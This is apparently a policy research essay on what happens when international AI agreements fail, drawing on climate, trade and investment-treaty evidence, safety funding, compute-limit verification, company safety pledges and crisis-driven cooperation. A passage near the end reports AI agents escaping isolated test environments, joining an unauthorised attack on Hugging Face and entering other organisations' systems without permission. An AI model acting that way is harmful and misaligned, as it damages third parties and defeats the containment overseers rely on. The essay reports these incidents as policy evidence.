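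In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025, just after the summit. They asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose one of the listed options, more than half preferred either a multinational partnership or one between government and business. 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and 72% rated their concern about China taking the lead at 6 or more. People who worried more about China were not clearly less likely to choose a multinational partnership. There was no survey before the summit, so nobody can tell whether these opinions had changed.

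Two conjoint experiments, one before the summit and one after it, found support for international rules in several countries. *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, by Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, presents early results from 45,135 people surveyed in Britain, China, Germany, India, Japan and the United States between June and August 2024. Participants most strongly preferred agreements with many members. They also wanted some means of enforcement and preferred the UN to lead. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment conducted in December 2025 in seven countries, five of which were also in the 2024 study. Citizens tended to prefer international collaboration to national authority. The two experiments used different questions, so they cannot show whether support changed between them.

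The 2024 experiment comes closest to varying whether rivals take part. Participants learned that 40, 80, 120 or 160 of the world's 195 countries would join, and which government or body had written the proposal, but not which countries would stay out. An agreement with 160 members could include both the United States and China or neither, and Americans in the climate experiment cared a lot about whether China was a member.

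Which countries stay out may matter even more for AI. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer think reciprocity has become less important to the public in climate policy but remains important in trade and security. Many Americans see AI partly as a contest. Gallup found that 85% believe a global competition for the most advanced AI is under way, and 79% think it important for the United States to have better AI than other countries. People who would cut coal use while China burned more might still refuse to restrain American AI companies if Chinese companies faced no such limits. The climate results may therefore be too optimistic a guide to public support for agreements that limit powerful AI models.

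Public opinion on AI could also be more open to partisan influence than opinion on climate change. In the same Gallup poll, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development was slower, a narrow gap by American standards. The withdrawal forecasts that Arias and Bassan-Nygate used changed concern about the climate in Argentina, where the issue is less polarized, but not in the United States. If opinion on AI works the same way, a president who repeatedly attacked AI agreements might change his supporters' views of the technology's risks as well as of the agreements.

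### An experiment that would isolate the effect

None of these studies tested how people react when an AI agreement fails. Researchers could test this by having survey respondents read about a fictional summit set in the near future. One group, the neutral group, would read only that governments had met to discuss limits on the most powerful models. Other groups would read that all the major powers had agreed, that a rival had refused, that their own government had refused, or that the talks had ended without an agreed text. Comparing these groups with the neutral group would show whether a failure lowers trust or a success raises it, which Tingley and Tomz could not determine.

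Participants would then rate their trust in AI, in their own government and in international bodies separately. They would also say whether they supported another attempt at an agreement, national safety rules in the meantime, both or neither. To separate the effect of the failure from the effect of loyalty to a leader, the researchers could omit the leader's name for half of those who read about their own government's refusal. Detecting a difference of 5 points between any two groups would take about 1,600 people in each group, or 8,000 per country. Comparing supporters of different parties would take more.

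A second interview some months later would show whether any loss of trust lasted. Researchers could also survey the same people before and after a real meeting, such as the UN dialogue in New York in May 2027, and ask whether they had heard of it.

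## Investment and funding after an agreement fails

Companies and funders may react to a failed agreement even if the public hardly notices it. An agreement can affect their spending in two ways. It can create demand for something nobody would otherwise buy. For example, a treaty that required independent tests of AI models would create work for testers. It can also reduce uncertainty about future rules, which makes it safer to pay for a factory or data centre that takes years to earn back its cost. Climate policy offers a test of the first effect, and trade and investment treaties a test of the second.

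### The market that the Kyoto Protocol created

The Kyoto Protocol let rich countries meet part of their emissions targets by paying for cuts in developing countries. Under its Clean Development Mechanism, a company that invested in a project there, such as generating electricity from waste, earned a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide the project avoided. Companies and governments in Europe and Japan bought the credits to meet their own emissions limits, and hardly anyone had any other reason to buy them.

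The Kyoto Protocol's targets ran out at the end of 2012. After the Copenhagen talks failed, governments agreed in December 2012 to extend the protocol to 2020, but Japan took no new target and the United States had never joined. The protocol therefore remained legally in force but lost Japan, one of the main buyers of its carbon credits.

| Date | Price of a credit |
|---|---|
| 2008 (peak) | €25 |
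| 14 December 2011 | €3.80 |
| 2012 (low) | €0.50 |
| December 2014 | About 30 cents |
| Around 2020 | €1 to €2 |

Most of these prices come from a column for CEPR, a network of economists, by a member of the board that ran the mechanism. The 2011 price comes from Treasury & Risk (2012) and the 2014 one from Global Issues' *Q&A* (2014). Companies also registered fewer new projects after 2012, according to the column. They had registered nearly 6,600 by then and added only 1,200 in the next eight or so years.

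The drop in projects after 2012 looks steeper than it was because companies registered some projects early. The CDM Executive Board's *Annual Report 2012* (2012) records the registration of the 4,000th project that year. If both counts are right, companies registered about 2,600 more within months, probably to qualify before the rules changed.

The timing of the price collapse suggests that the weak successor was not the only cause. About €21 of the €24.50 fall came before 2012 began, while the original targets were still in force. Traders could see by then that a strong successor was unlikely, but Europe was also in an economic slump. Factories that produce less emit less and need fewer credits. When the research institute ZEW surveyed carbon market experts in January 2012, most of those who had lowered their price forecasts blamed Europe's economic outlook.

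European emission allowances help to separate the two causes. The European Union issues these permits under its own law, so they would have kept their use even if Kyoto had lapsed, but the slump reduced demand for them too. In 2011 the allowances lost about 50% of their value and the credits about 60%, which left credits worth about a fifth less relative to allowances than at the start of the year. The slump can therefore explain most of the credits' fall in 2011, but not their further 87% fall in 2012, when allowances ended the year not far below where they had begun.

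Something specific to credits must have caused the second collapse, and there were too many of them. European companies could use only a limited number in place of allowances. I4CE's *Will there still be a market price for CERs and ERUs* put total demand at 1.6 to 1.9 billion tonnes and supply at around 300 million tonnes a year. The mechanism had issued about 1.2 billion credits by the end of 2012, so new credits would have filled the remaining demand in one to two and a half years. Supply could not fall quickly, because a company that has built a project will usually keep collecting credits from it at almost any price.

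But credits are in surplus only when there are too few buyers. If a stronger successor had led Japan and others to buy 300 million tonnes a year, they could have absorbed the whole annual supply. According to the column, the buyers were therefore to blame, because the EU stopped accepting most credits from outside the least developed countries and Japan gave up its target and its purchases after the Fukushima nuclear accident. These were political choices, but Japan's followed an earthquake and the EU wanted to prop up the price of its own allowances. A global agreement would have made both choices harder but might not have prevented them.

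The mechanism shows that investment can fall quickly when an agreement stops creating demand, and national laws can restore some of it. South Africa introduced a carbon tax in 2019 that companies could partly pay with credits, and firms in China, Mexico and South Africa accounted for most of the new projects. The losses also affected later diplomacy. When the EU proposed limits on carrying old credits over into the Paris Agreement, the developing countries whose companies had accumulated them objected strongly.

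### Carbon and share prices around Copenhagen and the American exit

Market prices react faster than project counts, so they can tie a loss more closely to a particular failure. On 21 December 2009, the first trading day after Copenhagen, European carbon allowances closed 8.62% lower at €12.41 a tonne, according to City AM's *Copenhagen disappointment hammers the European carbon trading markets*. *Carbon market takes a hit after summit* (Beard, 2009) reported that they had already fallen 6% at the end of the previous week. Together, the two falls come to about 14%, and a study that began on 21 December would miss a large part of that loss.

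European carbon permits lost value after the conference, even though it changed no European law. According to EUobserver, the EU had promised to raise its 2020 target from a 20% cut in emissions to a 30% cut if other powers made the effort too. Traders had hoped for the tighter target, which would have made permits scarcer. The failure lowered the price because the EU's own target depended on the outcome. Few governments have attached a comparable promise to an AI summit.

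Effects on share prices are harder to find. *Stock Market Reactions to International Climate Negotiations*, by Schütze, Aleksovski and Mozetič, is an event study of the summits from 2009 to 2016 and the American announcement in June 2017. It compares 187 "green" companies with 186 heavy emitters, from one trading day before each event to four days after it. Before 2013 the summits mainly affected the green companies. Heavy emitters began to lose value around later summits, especially Paris in 2015.

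The study's list of green companies dates from August 2016, so it contains firms that were large and successful by then. It leaves out any that went bankrupt after Copenhagen, which may hide some of the damage.

Even investors in polluting companies sometimes favour a tougher outcome from climate talks. *Market Responses to Global Governance* (Genovese, 2020) studied 38 large European firms that received free emission allowances. Between 2005 and 2007, their shares gained when climate summits took decisions that were likely to bring more cheap carbon credits. Similar firms outside Europe did not gain. From 2008 to 2010, a period that includes the Copenhagen summit, the decisions had no clear effect. Genovese attributes the change to Europe's plans for stricter rules at home. A technology company might likewise welcome an international AI agreement that was milder than the national law it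 expected to face.

Studies differ on how markets responded even to a successful agreement. Kruse, Mohnen and Sato (2020) found returns up to 10% higher for green American firms after the Paris Agreement, but Mukanjari and Sterner (2017), in *Do Markets Trump Politics?*, found only moderate effects on energy companies, perhaps because investors expected a deal. Antoniuk and Leirvik (2021), in *Climate change events and stock market returns*, argue that the agreement was a surprise and find that clean energy funds gained from it. They also find that these funds gained after hackers leaked climate scientists' emails in November 2009, although they had predicted that the leak would hurt the funds. Because the result contradicted the prediction, explanations proposed afterwards should be treated with caution.

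The American exit from the Paris Agreement moved share prices very little. Shen (2017) reported in *Solar Stocks Are Predicting the Paris Agreement Might Not be Dead Yet* that shares in several solar companies fell when the news leaked, and that the six hit hardest lost $227 million between them. But coal shares also slipped, according to BloombergNEF's *Trump's Paris Adieu Is a Win for Coal and Oil*, even though coal companies stood to benefit. Sustainalytics, which rates companies on their environmental record, found a negligible effect on two clean energy indices. In a master's thesis, *Climate Responsibility Premium*, Gouveia examined the exit together with Donald Trump's election and his choice of environment chief, and found that both carbon-intensive and environmentally responsible companies gained from these events.

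Trump had campaigned on leaving the Paris Agreement, so market prices probably already reflected much of the news. The exit also didn't change American energy law. BloombergNEF's analysts thought market forces and national policies mattered far more to energy demand than the agreement did.

### Uncertainty about future rules

The second mechanism works even if an agreement changes no rule at all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a factory costs 100 and cannot be resold. It will be worth 140 if tariffs stay low and 40 if they rise, and the owner will know which within a year. Waiting a year reduces any profit by a factor of 1.1. If q is the probability that tariffs rise, then:

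- building now is worth 140(1 − q) + 40q − 100 = 40 − 100q
- waiting, and building only if tariffs stay low, is worth (1 − q) × 40 / 1.1 ≈ 36.4(1 − q)

Building the factory now is better than waiting only if q, the risk that the tariff will change, is below about 6%. At a risk of 10%, building now has an expected profit of 30, but the owner still does better to wait. A treaty that removed the risk would lead the owner to build at once, even though the tariff had not changed.

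Handley and Limão's *Trade and Investment under Policy Uncertainty* finds that uncertainty about trade policy reduces exporters' investment and entry into foreign markets, and that trade agreements are valuable to exporters even when tariffs are already low or zero. For example, before China joined the World Trade Organization, Congress could have returned Chinese goods to the very high tariffs of the 1930s in any year. The United States ended that threat when China joined. A working version of Handley and Limão's 2017 paper, *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare*, attributes 22 to 30% of Chinese exports to the United States after accession to the reduced uncertainty.

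That result concerns an agreement that succeeded. If such an agreement later collapsed, the uncertainty would presumably return. If negotiators never reached a deal, exporters would be no worse off than before, except for any money they had spent expecting one. A failed negotiation can also reduce uncertainty, because a company waiting to see whether new limits were coming now knows that they are not.

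Bilateral investment treaties offer evidence about agreements that ended. These treaties usually let foreign investors who believe a government has treated them unfairly claim compensation before an international tribunal instead of the local courts. India faced a growing number of such claims and decided to end most of its treaties. It could end each one only after a minimum term, which the two governments had fixed years earlier. The date each treaty ended therefore had little to do with how the partner country's investors were doing at the time, which makes India unusually suitable for a difference-in-differences study.

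*The effects of India's bilateral investment treaties termination on foreign direct investment* (Kotyrlo and Kalachyhin, 2023) found that investment fell significantly from the countries whose treaties ended, with estimates of the fall reaching more than 30%. Investment from countries that had kept their treaty, or had never had one, did not show the same drop, so investors seem to have reacted to losing a legal protection rather than to a general sign of hostility. Some of the money also appears to have reached India through third countries whose treaties were still in force, so the figures for individual partners overstate the total loss.

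The campaign group Public Citizen, which opposes these tribunals, reaches the opposite conclusion. It looked at five countries, including India, and found that investment from former treaty partners rose in over half the cases. This does not show that the treaties were useless, because investment often grows as economies grow and might have risen faster had the treaties stayed in force.

Countries also choose when to leave a treaty. *Strategized Exit* (Wu, 2024), an analysis of 473 treaties, found that countries that had become more attractive to business were more likely to end a treaty on their own. Wu interprets this as a way to gain leverage in renegotiation. Investors may keep coming to such countries anyway, so comparing their investment with that of other countries could understate the harm from ending a treaty. Most of the treaties protect existing investments for 5 to 20 years after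 termination, so any damage should fall mainly on new investments.

Starting an agreement does not always have the opposite effect of ending one. Kim and Steinbach found that reformed and newly enforced investment agreements had no effect on investment. They attribute this to recent agreements being less open to investors. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that the damage to a state that leaves an international organization depends on the earlier reputations of both the state and the organization.

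None of the AI declarations gives investors a right comparable to the one they lost in India, so the refusals to sign the Paris declaration removed no protection that anyone could have relied on. The Indian evidence would become more relevant if governments made a binding agreement, such as one guaranteeing access to chips, and a major supplier then left it.

### Safety funding

Safety funding has so far depended on national budgets and private donors, since no summit text has required anyone to pay for AI testing. The table lists some of the larger or better-known commitments.

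| Date | Funder | Commitment | Nearest summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | British government | £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI safety institute | Seven months before Bletchley |
| October 2023 | AI companies and philanthropists | Over $10 million for an AI Safety Fund | A week before Bletchley |
| March 2024 | US Congress | Up to $10 million for the American institute | Two months before Seoul |
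| April 2024 | Canadian government | C$50 million over five years for an institute | A month before Seoul |
| May 2024 | British government | £8.5 million in research grants | At Seoul |
| February 2025 | Open Philanthropy | About $40 million for technical safety research | Days before the Paris refusals |
| July 2025 | British government and partners | £15 million for research on controlling advanced AI | Five months after Paris |

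These sums cover different periods and purposes, so adding them up would mean little. Most were announced shortly before or at a summit. Governments like to have something to announce when they meet, so a summit may attract money whatever happens to its final text. It may also mostly affect the timing of announcements, if ministers hold back ones they would have made anyway.

The United States endorsed the texts from both Bletchley and Seoul, yet Congress gave the American institute about a tenth of what Britain had provided to start its own. The Biden administration asked for nearly $50 million for the following year, but in March 2025 Congress passed a law that kept most agencies near their 2024 levels. The American budget was therefore already modest before the United States refused to sign in Paris and before the change of government, though both may have made an increase less likely.

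Britain refused to sign the declaration in Paris but continued to fund AI safety work. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* cites Britain's continued support for its institute and for ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research and has a £59 million programme on AI safety. The paper suggests that Britain may see its safety expertise as a competitive advantage. The fund that Britain announced in July 2025 also included Canada's institute, although Canada had signed the declaration.

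The largest private commitment in the table cannot have been a reaction to Paris either, because Open Philanthropy, an American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited applications on 6 February 2025, five days before the summit closed. A donation planned months in advance is weak evidence of what donors do after a failure. Some might conclude that research has little chance of influencing policy and give less, rather than stepping in for governments.

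The failure in Paris may have reduced the attention safety researchers received before it reduced their funding. RUSI complains that the summit sidelined the scientists behind the International AI Safety Report. The summit also did not follow up with the companies that had promised in Seoul to publish safety plans by then. Officials who hear less about safety research may later find it easier to cut its budget. The commitments in the table end in July 2025, which is too soon to show such a decline.

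A better test would use annual spending instead of announcements. Researchers could compare the budgets of the institutes in Britain and the United States with those in Canada, Japan and other countries that signed in Paris, for several years before and after February 2025. They would need to record separately what each government promised, what its legislature approved and what the institute spent. Even then, they would have trouble separating the effects of the American refusal from those of the change of administration.

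### Commercial investment

The disagreements in Paris showed no sign of discouraging private investors. RUSI calls the summit "a successful fundraiser" and lists the sums that companies and governments announced around it. OpenAI had presented its $500 billion Stargate project in January, and the Bank of China had proposed $137 billion for AI infrastructure. France announced $112 billion at the summit. A group of European companies launched a €150 billion initiative, and the European Commission presented programmes worth €58 billion in total.

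These announcements are not evidence that the refusals attracted investment. Negotiating a data centre deal takes months, so the investors must have made most of their decisions before anyone knew who would sign. Many of the sums are targets spread over several years, and some of the money may never arrive.

Spending has grown very quickly since then. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, according to a count made after their first-quarter results (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Amazon has since raised its plan to $220 billion (Fortune, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*), and Alphabet has raised its plan to between $195 and $205 billion (SiliconANGLE, *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending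 yet again*). Alphabet's shares fell after the increase, which suggests that its investors were more worried about the cost of data centres than about international rules.

Spending kept growing after the Paris summit, which suggests that the failure there did not deter investors. The growth does not show that failure encouraged them, because better models and rising demand would have pushed spending up anyway. The companies also kept spending after the New Delhi summit in February 2026, where the United States and Britain both signed.

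Investors probably hardly noticed the rejection of the Paris text. The text set no limit on computing power, so rejecting it saved companies no money. For a similar reason, the American exit from the climate agreement had little effect on share prices, even though it was a withdrawal from a treaty. National decisions, by contrast, can change profits directly. When the United States restricts chip exports to China, for example, a chip maker loses customers.

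Investment may also cause agreements to fail. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that governments avoid limits because they want to win the race for AI or at least keep access to it. They cite private AI investment of $110 billion in the United States and total AI investment of $98 billion in China, far more than most states can spend. They also note that Britain promised to regulate AI and then concentrated on attracting American investment. If they are right, high investment and weak agreements will occur together even if failed agreements do not attract investment.

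If the United States and China were close to a binding treaty that capped the size of AI models, its collapse could raise the share prices of companies that build large models and of their suppliers. It could also hurt companies that had prepared to check compliance, much as the Kyoto Protocol's weak renewal hurt those that had invested in carbon credits.

### What an event study of an AI summit would need

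The size of the reaction an event study could find depends on how likely traders thought the agreement was and how much it would have cost the companies. If traders gave the agreement a probability p, and it would destroy a fraction L of a company's value, the company's share price before the summit is (1 − pL) times what it would be without an agreement. If the talks fail, the price should rise by pL / (1 − pL). For a treaty with a 5% chance of being agreed that would destroy 20% of the company's value, the rise is about 1%. If the talks were over a declaration that would cost the company nothing, the price should not rise, even if traders were surprised by the refusal to sign.

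Researchers would therefore need an independent estimate of p, perhaps from a prediction market or from analysts' forecasts made before the summit. They would also need to know the hour when the news first leaked. In Paris, the American refusal to sign was easier to predict than the British one, but traders learned of both on the same day, so researchers cannot separate their effects on share prices.

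Choosing which companies to study would also be difficult. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the developers with the most to lose from strict limits, had no publicly traded shares in February 2025. Microsoft and Alphabet did, but they also earn money from many other products. Chip makers are more exposed to limits on AI, and researchers could compare them with technology companies that do little AI work.

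Other news could easily hide the effect of a failed agreement on share prices. On 27 January 2025, two weeks before the Paris declaration, Nvidia lost about 17% of its value after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. A study that used January to estimate how Nvidia's shares normally move would predict their February movements poorly. The investment pledges at the Paris summit would also have raised some of the shares being studied.

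Finally, AI companies' shares tend to rise and fall together, which makes the effect of a failed agreement harder to detect. Suppose researchers study 20 companies whose daily returns vary by 2 percentage points for company-specific reasons. If these movements were unrelated, an average change of about 0.9% on the day would stand out from chance. With a correlation of 0.3 between companies, the threshold rises to about 2.3%, so the 1% effect in the example would not stand out. Antoniuk and Leirvik correct for this kind of correlation in their study of climate events. Combining six similar failures would lower the threshold to about 0.9%, but researchers would still miss a 1% effect almost half the time. So far, the United States has refused only two summit texts on AI, and neither would have limited what a company could build.

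## Which features of AI change the consequences of failure

A treaty that capped the size of AI models would differ from the naval and climate treaties in some ways that make failure more damaging and in others that make it easier to recover from.

### Two countries hold most of the capability

A limit on the most advanced AI models depends far more on the United States and China than on any other country. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did nothing to stop others, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. By these estimates, a Chinese refusal would shorten the delay from about two years to six months, and an American refusal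 would eliminate it because the leading country would carry on. Climate agreements depend less on any one member. When the United States left the Paris Agreement, the remaining members still produced most of the world's emissions and could still cut them.

An agreement that needs fewer parties is also easier to reach, or to reach again after a failure. If each government has a 70% chance of accepting a text, the chance that all of them accept it is 49% with two governments and about 17% with five. These figures assume that governments decide independently, but rivals do not, since a term that attracts the United States may put China off.

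Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, warn that a rival will not see a plan as fair if it makes one country's technological lead permanent. They think an agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability in AI would mean and see a benefit in mutual restraint. If they are right, the small number of parties helps only once those two conditions are met.

Countries other than the United States and China also have influence over AI development. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them. If the United States and China failed to agree, these suppliers could still slow development by restricting what they sell, although the Dutch government has so far used this power mainly to support American export controls. Countries outside the main agreements also have reason to resent them. *Architecture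 Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that seven states had joined all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while about a hundred had joined none.

### What inspectors could and could not check

Most proposed treaties limit "training compute", the number of calculations a computer performs to train a model. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes other proposals that would start regulating at thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a ten-thousandfold range.

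Inspectors cannot count calculations directly, so they would count and watch chips. Scher and colleagues would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would need about four years to reach the banned level, but only two weeks to reach the level that requires approval. The limit would therefore work well against large secret projects but poorly against small ones.

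Researchers disagree about how easily inspectors could find a secret computing centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes using infrared satellite images, equipment suppliers' records and inspections of suspicious sites. It also proposes checking building designs to rule out hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers secret centres hard to detect and recommends tracking the chips instead. It adds that protecting checks against highly capable AI may be very hard. The table lists these proposals and their main gaps.

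| What a treaty might restrict | How inspectors could check | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Owning large numbers of chips | Sales records, mandatory reports, intelligence, inspections | Chips that owners bought before tracking began |
| How declared centres use chips | Inspectors on site, cameras, later perhaps devices in the chips | Inspectors may see commercial or military secrets |
| Training on many small, scattered clusters | Whistleblowers, records of who has held each chip | No large building to find |
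| Research on better training methods | Interviews, whistleblowers | Ideas leave little physical trace |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Tests of what the model can do | Tests cannot prove that a model is safe |

Weak checks allow suspicion to persist. Suppose a government thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival is running a secret AI project. If inspectors would find such a project 90% of the time, an inspection that finds nothing lowers the suspicion to about 6%. If inspectors would find it 30% of the time, the suspicion falls only to about 32%. A government that is more suspicious because talks have just failed needs better checks to be equally reassured.

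Inspections will be hard to secure in a later AI agreement. Wilkinson and colleagues say that China cannot accept rules that give outsiders access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or to the way it was trained. Counting chips doesn't require access to the weights, but foreign inspectors would still have to enter the building where the chips are kept. Hatz summarizes research on nuclear safety, which found that countries needed a lot of trust before they would share the more complex technologies, because sharing could expose secrets. A failed agreement could therefore weaken the trust that inspections depend on.

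Scher and colleagues are more optimistic, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips that come from only a few suppliers. If they are right, a treaty's failure would do more harm, because governments would lose a system that worked. The loss would matter less if their critics are right, since the treaty would have given its members little assurance.

### The cost of a delay

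Six years passed between the Copenhagen climate conference and the Paris Agreement. The world kept emitting carbon dioxide, but governments could still measure it. A similar delay in reaching an AI agreement could make a limit much harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect chips to spread and supply bottlenecks to loosen the longer governments wait.

Better training methods would add to the problem. If the computing needed to train a model of a given ability halved every year (an invented figure), a model that now takes 10²⁴ calculations would take about 1.6 × 10²² after six years. The 16 chips that need four years to train it today could then do so in about three weeks. A treaty could still ban the model, but inspectors would have to look for hardware small enough to fit in a cupboard.

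Governments can limit this damage without an agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists verification methods that will work later only if research on them starts early. A country that funded this research after a failed summit would have more options at the next one.

Waiting also has advantages. Chesterman cites a dilemma described by the scholar David Collingridge in 1980, that rules are easier to impose early, when little is known, than later, when the evidence is better. A government that thinks the dangers are speculative will see a few years' delay as a chance to learn. The 1985 ozone convention took this approach, committing its members to research two years before binding limits followed. Finke doubts AI allows so much time, because ozone depletion was slow and roughly steady while AI progress is accelerating. He would impose limits first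 and use the time to decide when to relax them. The choice depends mainly on how long the current pace lasts, since a failed agreement would do much less harm if AI progress slowed.

### Whether company promises can fill the gap

Private companies decide what most frontier models can do and when to release them, so they could in principle adopt safety rules that governments fail to agree on. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set limits for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks within those limits. Such promises can sometimes cover companies in a country whose government stays out. The Chinese company Zhipu AI was one of the 16, although China's government did not endorse the ministers' statement at the same summit.

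But each company set its own limits and could change them. Anthropic, one of the signatories, had pledged to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy relied more on published safety plans and risk reports. Nobody outside the company had to consent to the change, whereas a state leaving a treaty usually has to give notice.

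This change shows that a company's restraint can depend on what its rivals do, as a navy's did in the 1930s, though there is no evidence that the refusals in Paris a year earlier caused it. Finke reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said in early 2026 that they would favour slower development but doubted that governments could agree on it. If companies will slow down only when their rivals do, their promises cannot replace an agreement that makes them all slow down.

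The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, asks for four layers of oversight rather than a pause: controls inside the company, a team that checks them, an external auditor and an independent committee of the board. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. Because the accord sets no common testing method and names no government-appointed auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, one company could pass an audit that another would fail.

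CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, so the accord is easier to verify than most summit declarations. But all six companies are American, and audits they arrange themselves will do little to reassure the Chinese government.

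The accord could still help a later treaty by producing standards that governments can copy. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that companies hold most of the information about what their models can do and how they fail, so any agreement will need their help. Governments can also turn voluntary promises into law, and Chesterman stresses that governments still have great power over markets, infrastructure and the companies. Company commitments can replace some of the technical work of a failed accord, such as testing and reporting incidents, but they are a poor substitute for limits that rivals must accept together.

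### Texts that bind nobody

Most international texts on AI have no legal force, so refusing to sign one should do less damage than leaving a treaty. For the same reason, signing one, as the United States did in New Delhi, is weak evidence of commitment.

A refusal can still reveal more than a signature. Suppose a government that would cooperate on AI safety signs a vague text 90% of the time, while one that would not cooperate signs it 80% of the time. An observer who puts the chance of cooperation at 60% should raise it to 63% if the government signs and lower it to 43% if it refuses. A refusal shifts the estimate more because almost every government signs such a text. The observer would learn much less from a text that some governments reject for being too weak.

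Some scholars put more trust in voluntary texts. A book by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas suggests that small, informal groups can settle norms that later become the basis for wider cooperation. Chesterman, who reviewed the book, replies that this takes time the rest of the world might not have.

Governments at the UN had drafted voluntary norms for state behaviour online by 2015. Two years later, the WannaCry attack locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries and disrupted British hospitals. Wilkinson and colleagues think the attack helped governments clarify that critical services such as healthcare were off limits. However, investigators linked the attack to North Korea, which the existing norms had evidently not restrained.

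### Whether accidents bring governments back

Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for the London think tank Chatham House, argue that a crisis may be needed to break the deadlock over AI, because a visible disaster can make inaction look worse than cooperation and weaken those who would normally block a deal. Their strongest example is the financial crisis of 2007–08, after which governments created the Financial Stability Board and stricter capital rules for banks. They also cite the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. Within five months, governments had adopted a convention requiring early notice of nuclear accidents. The planned US–China incident channel would do something similar for AI.

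They do not claim that any crisis will work. From their cases they conclude that four things make lasting rules more likely:

- People agree on what went wrong.
- The harm falls on all the major powers, so none can gain by blaming another.
- The public and politicians accept the experts in the field.
- Institutions that can coordinate a response already exist.

The financial crisis met these conditions. WannaCry led to reforms in Britain but few international rules, because no international body had the authority to respond. COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts, yet governments disputed its origin and competed for vaccines. The later Pandemic Agreement leaves important commitments non-binding.

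Chesterman makes a similar argument, pointing out that the League of Nations and the UN each followed a world war. But he also cites the Montreal Protocol as an example of swift action, and climate change as a crisis that has not led to enough swift action. These lists have the same selection problem as histories of famous treaties. The atomic bombings of 1945 were as great a shock as any, yet the first plan to control nuclear technology failed.

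In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be working in isolation, had joined the attack. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission. Meta also disclosed an incident that happened during testing.

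These incidents only partly met the four conditions. The companies admitted what had happened, and cybersecurity has respected experts. But the models were all American, so the Chinese government could treat the incidents as an American problem, and the two countries had no working channel for reporting them. The damage was also small compared with a banking collapse.

Governments responded on about the same scale. In September Trump and Xi agreed to set up the alert channel, and days later the companies signed the White House accord. Neither agreement limits what anyone may build. According to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said at the time of the summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

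The incidents may not have caused even this change. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the administration had set up voluntary government checks on new models in June, apparently because of the models' cybersecurity risks. The attack on Hugging Face came later, so officials were already reacting to what the models could do, and the incidents probably sped up a change that had begun.

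Supporters of the crisis argument can reply that the incidents were too small to count. They may be right, but the argument is hard to test if they can say the same of every incident that does not lead to a treaty. It would be fairer to state in advance how much harm would be enough. For example, if an AI failure shut down banks in both the United States and China, and the two governments still agreed to nothing binding within a year or two, that would be strong evidence against the argument.

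### Designs that could limit the damage

Governments cannot change most of these features, but they can write agreements that do less harm if they fail. One option is to decide at the start how an agreement can end. Finke proposes a cap on training compute that would last five years while a new organization worked out when raising the cap would be safe. If the members could not agree on the organization's conditions, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end. A member could leave earlier on four months' notice by citing extraordinary events.

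An exit clause makes joining less risky, particularly when a government's view of AI may change quickly. Requiring notice also warns the other members before one leaves. Finke chose a notice period of four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long. But the cap restricts only how members use their chips, so a government could assemble the chips before giving notice and begin training as soon as the four months were over.

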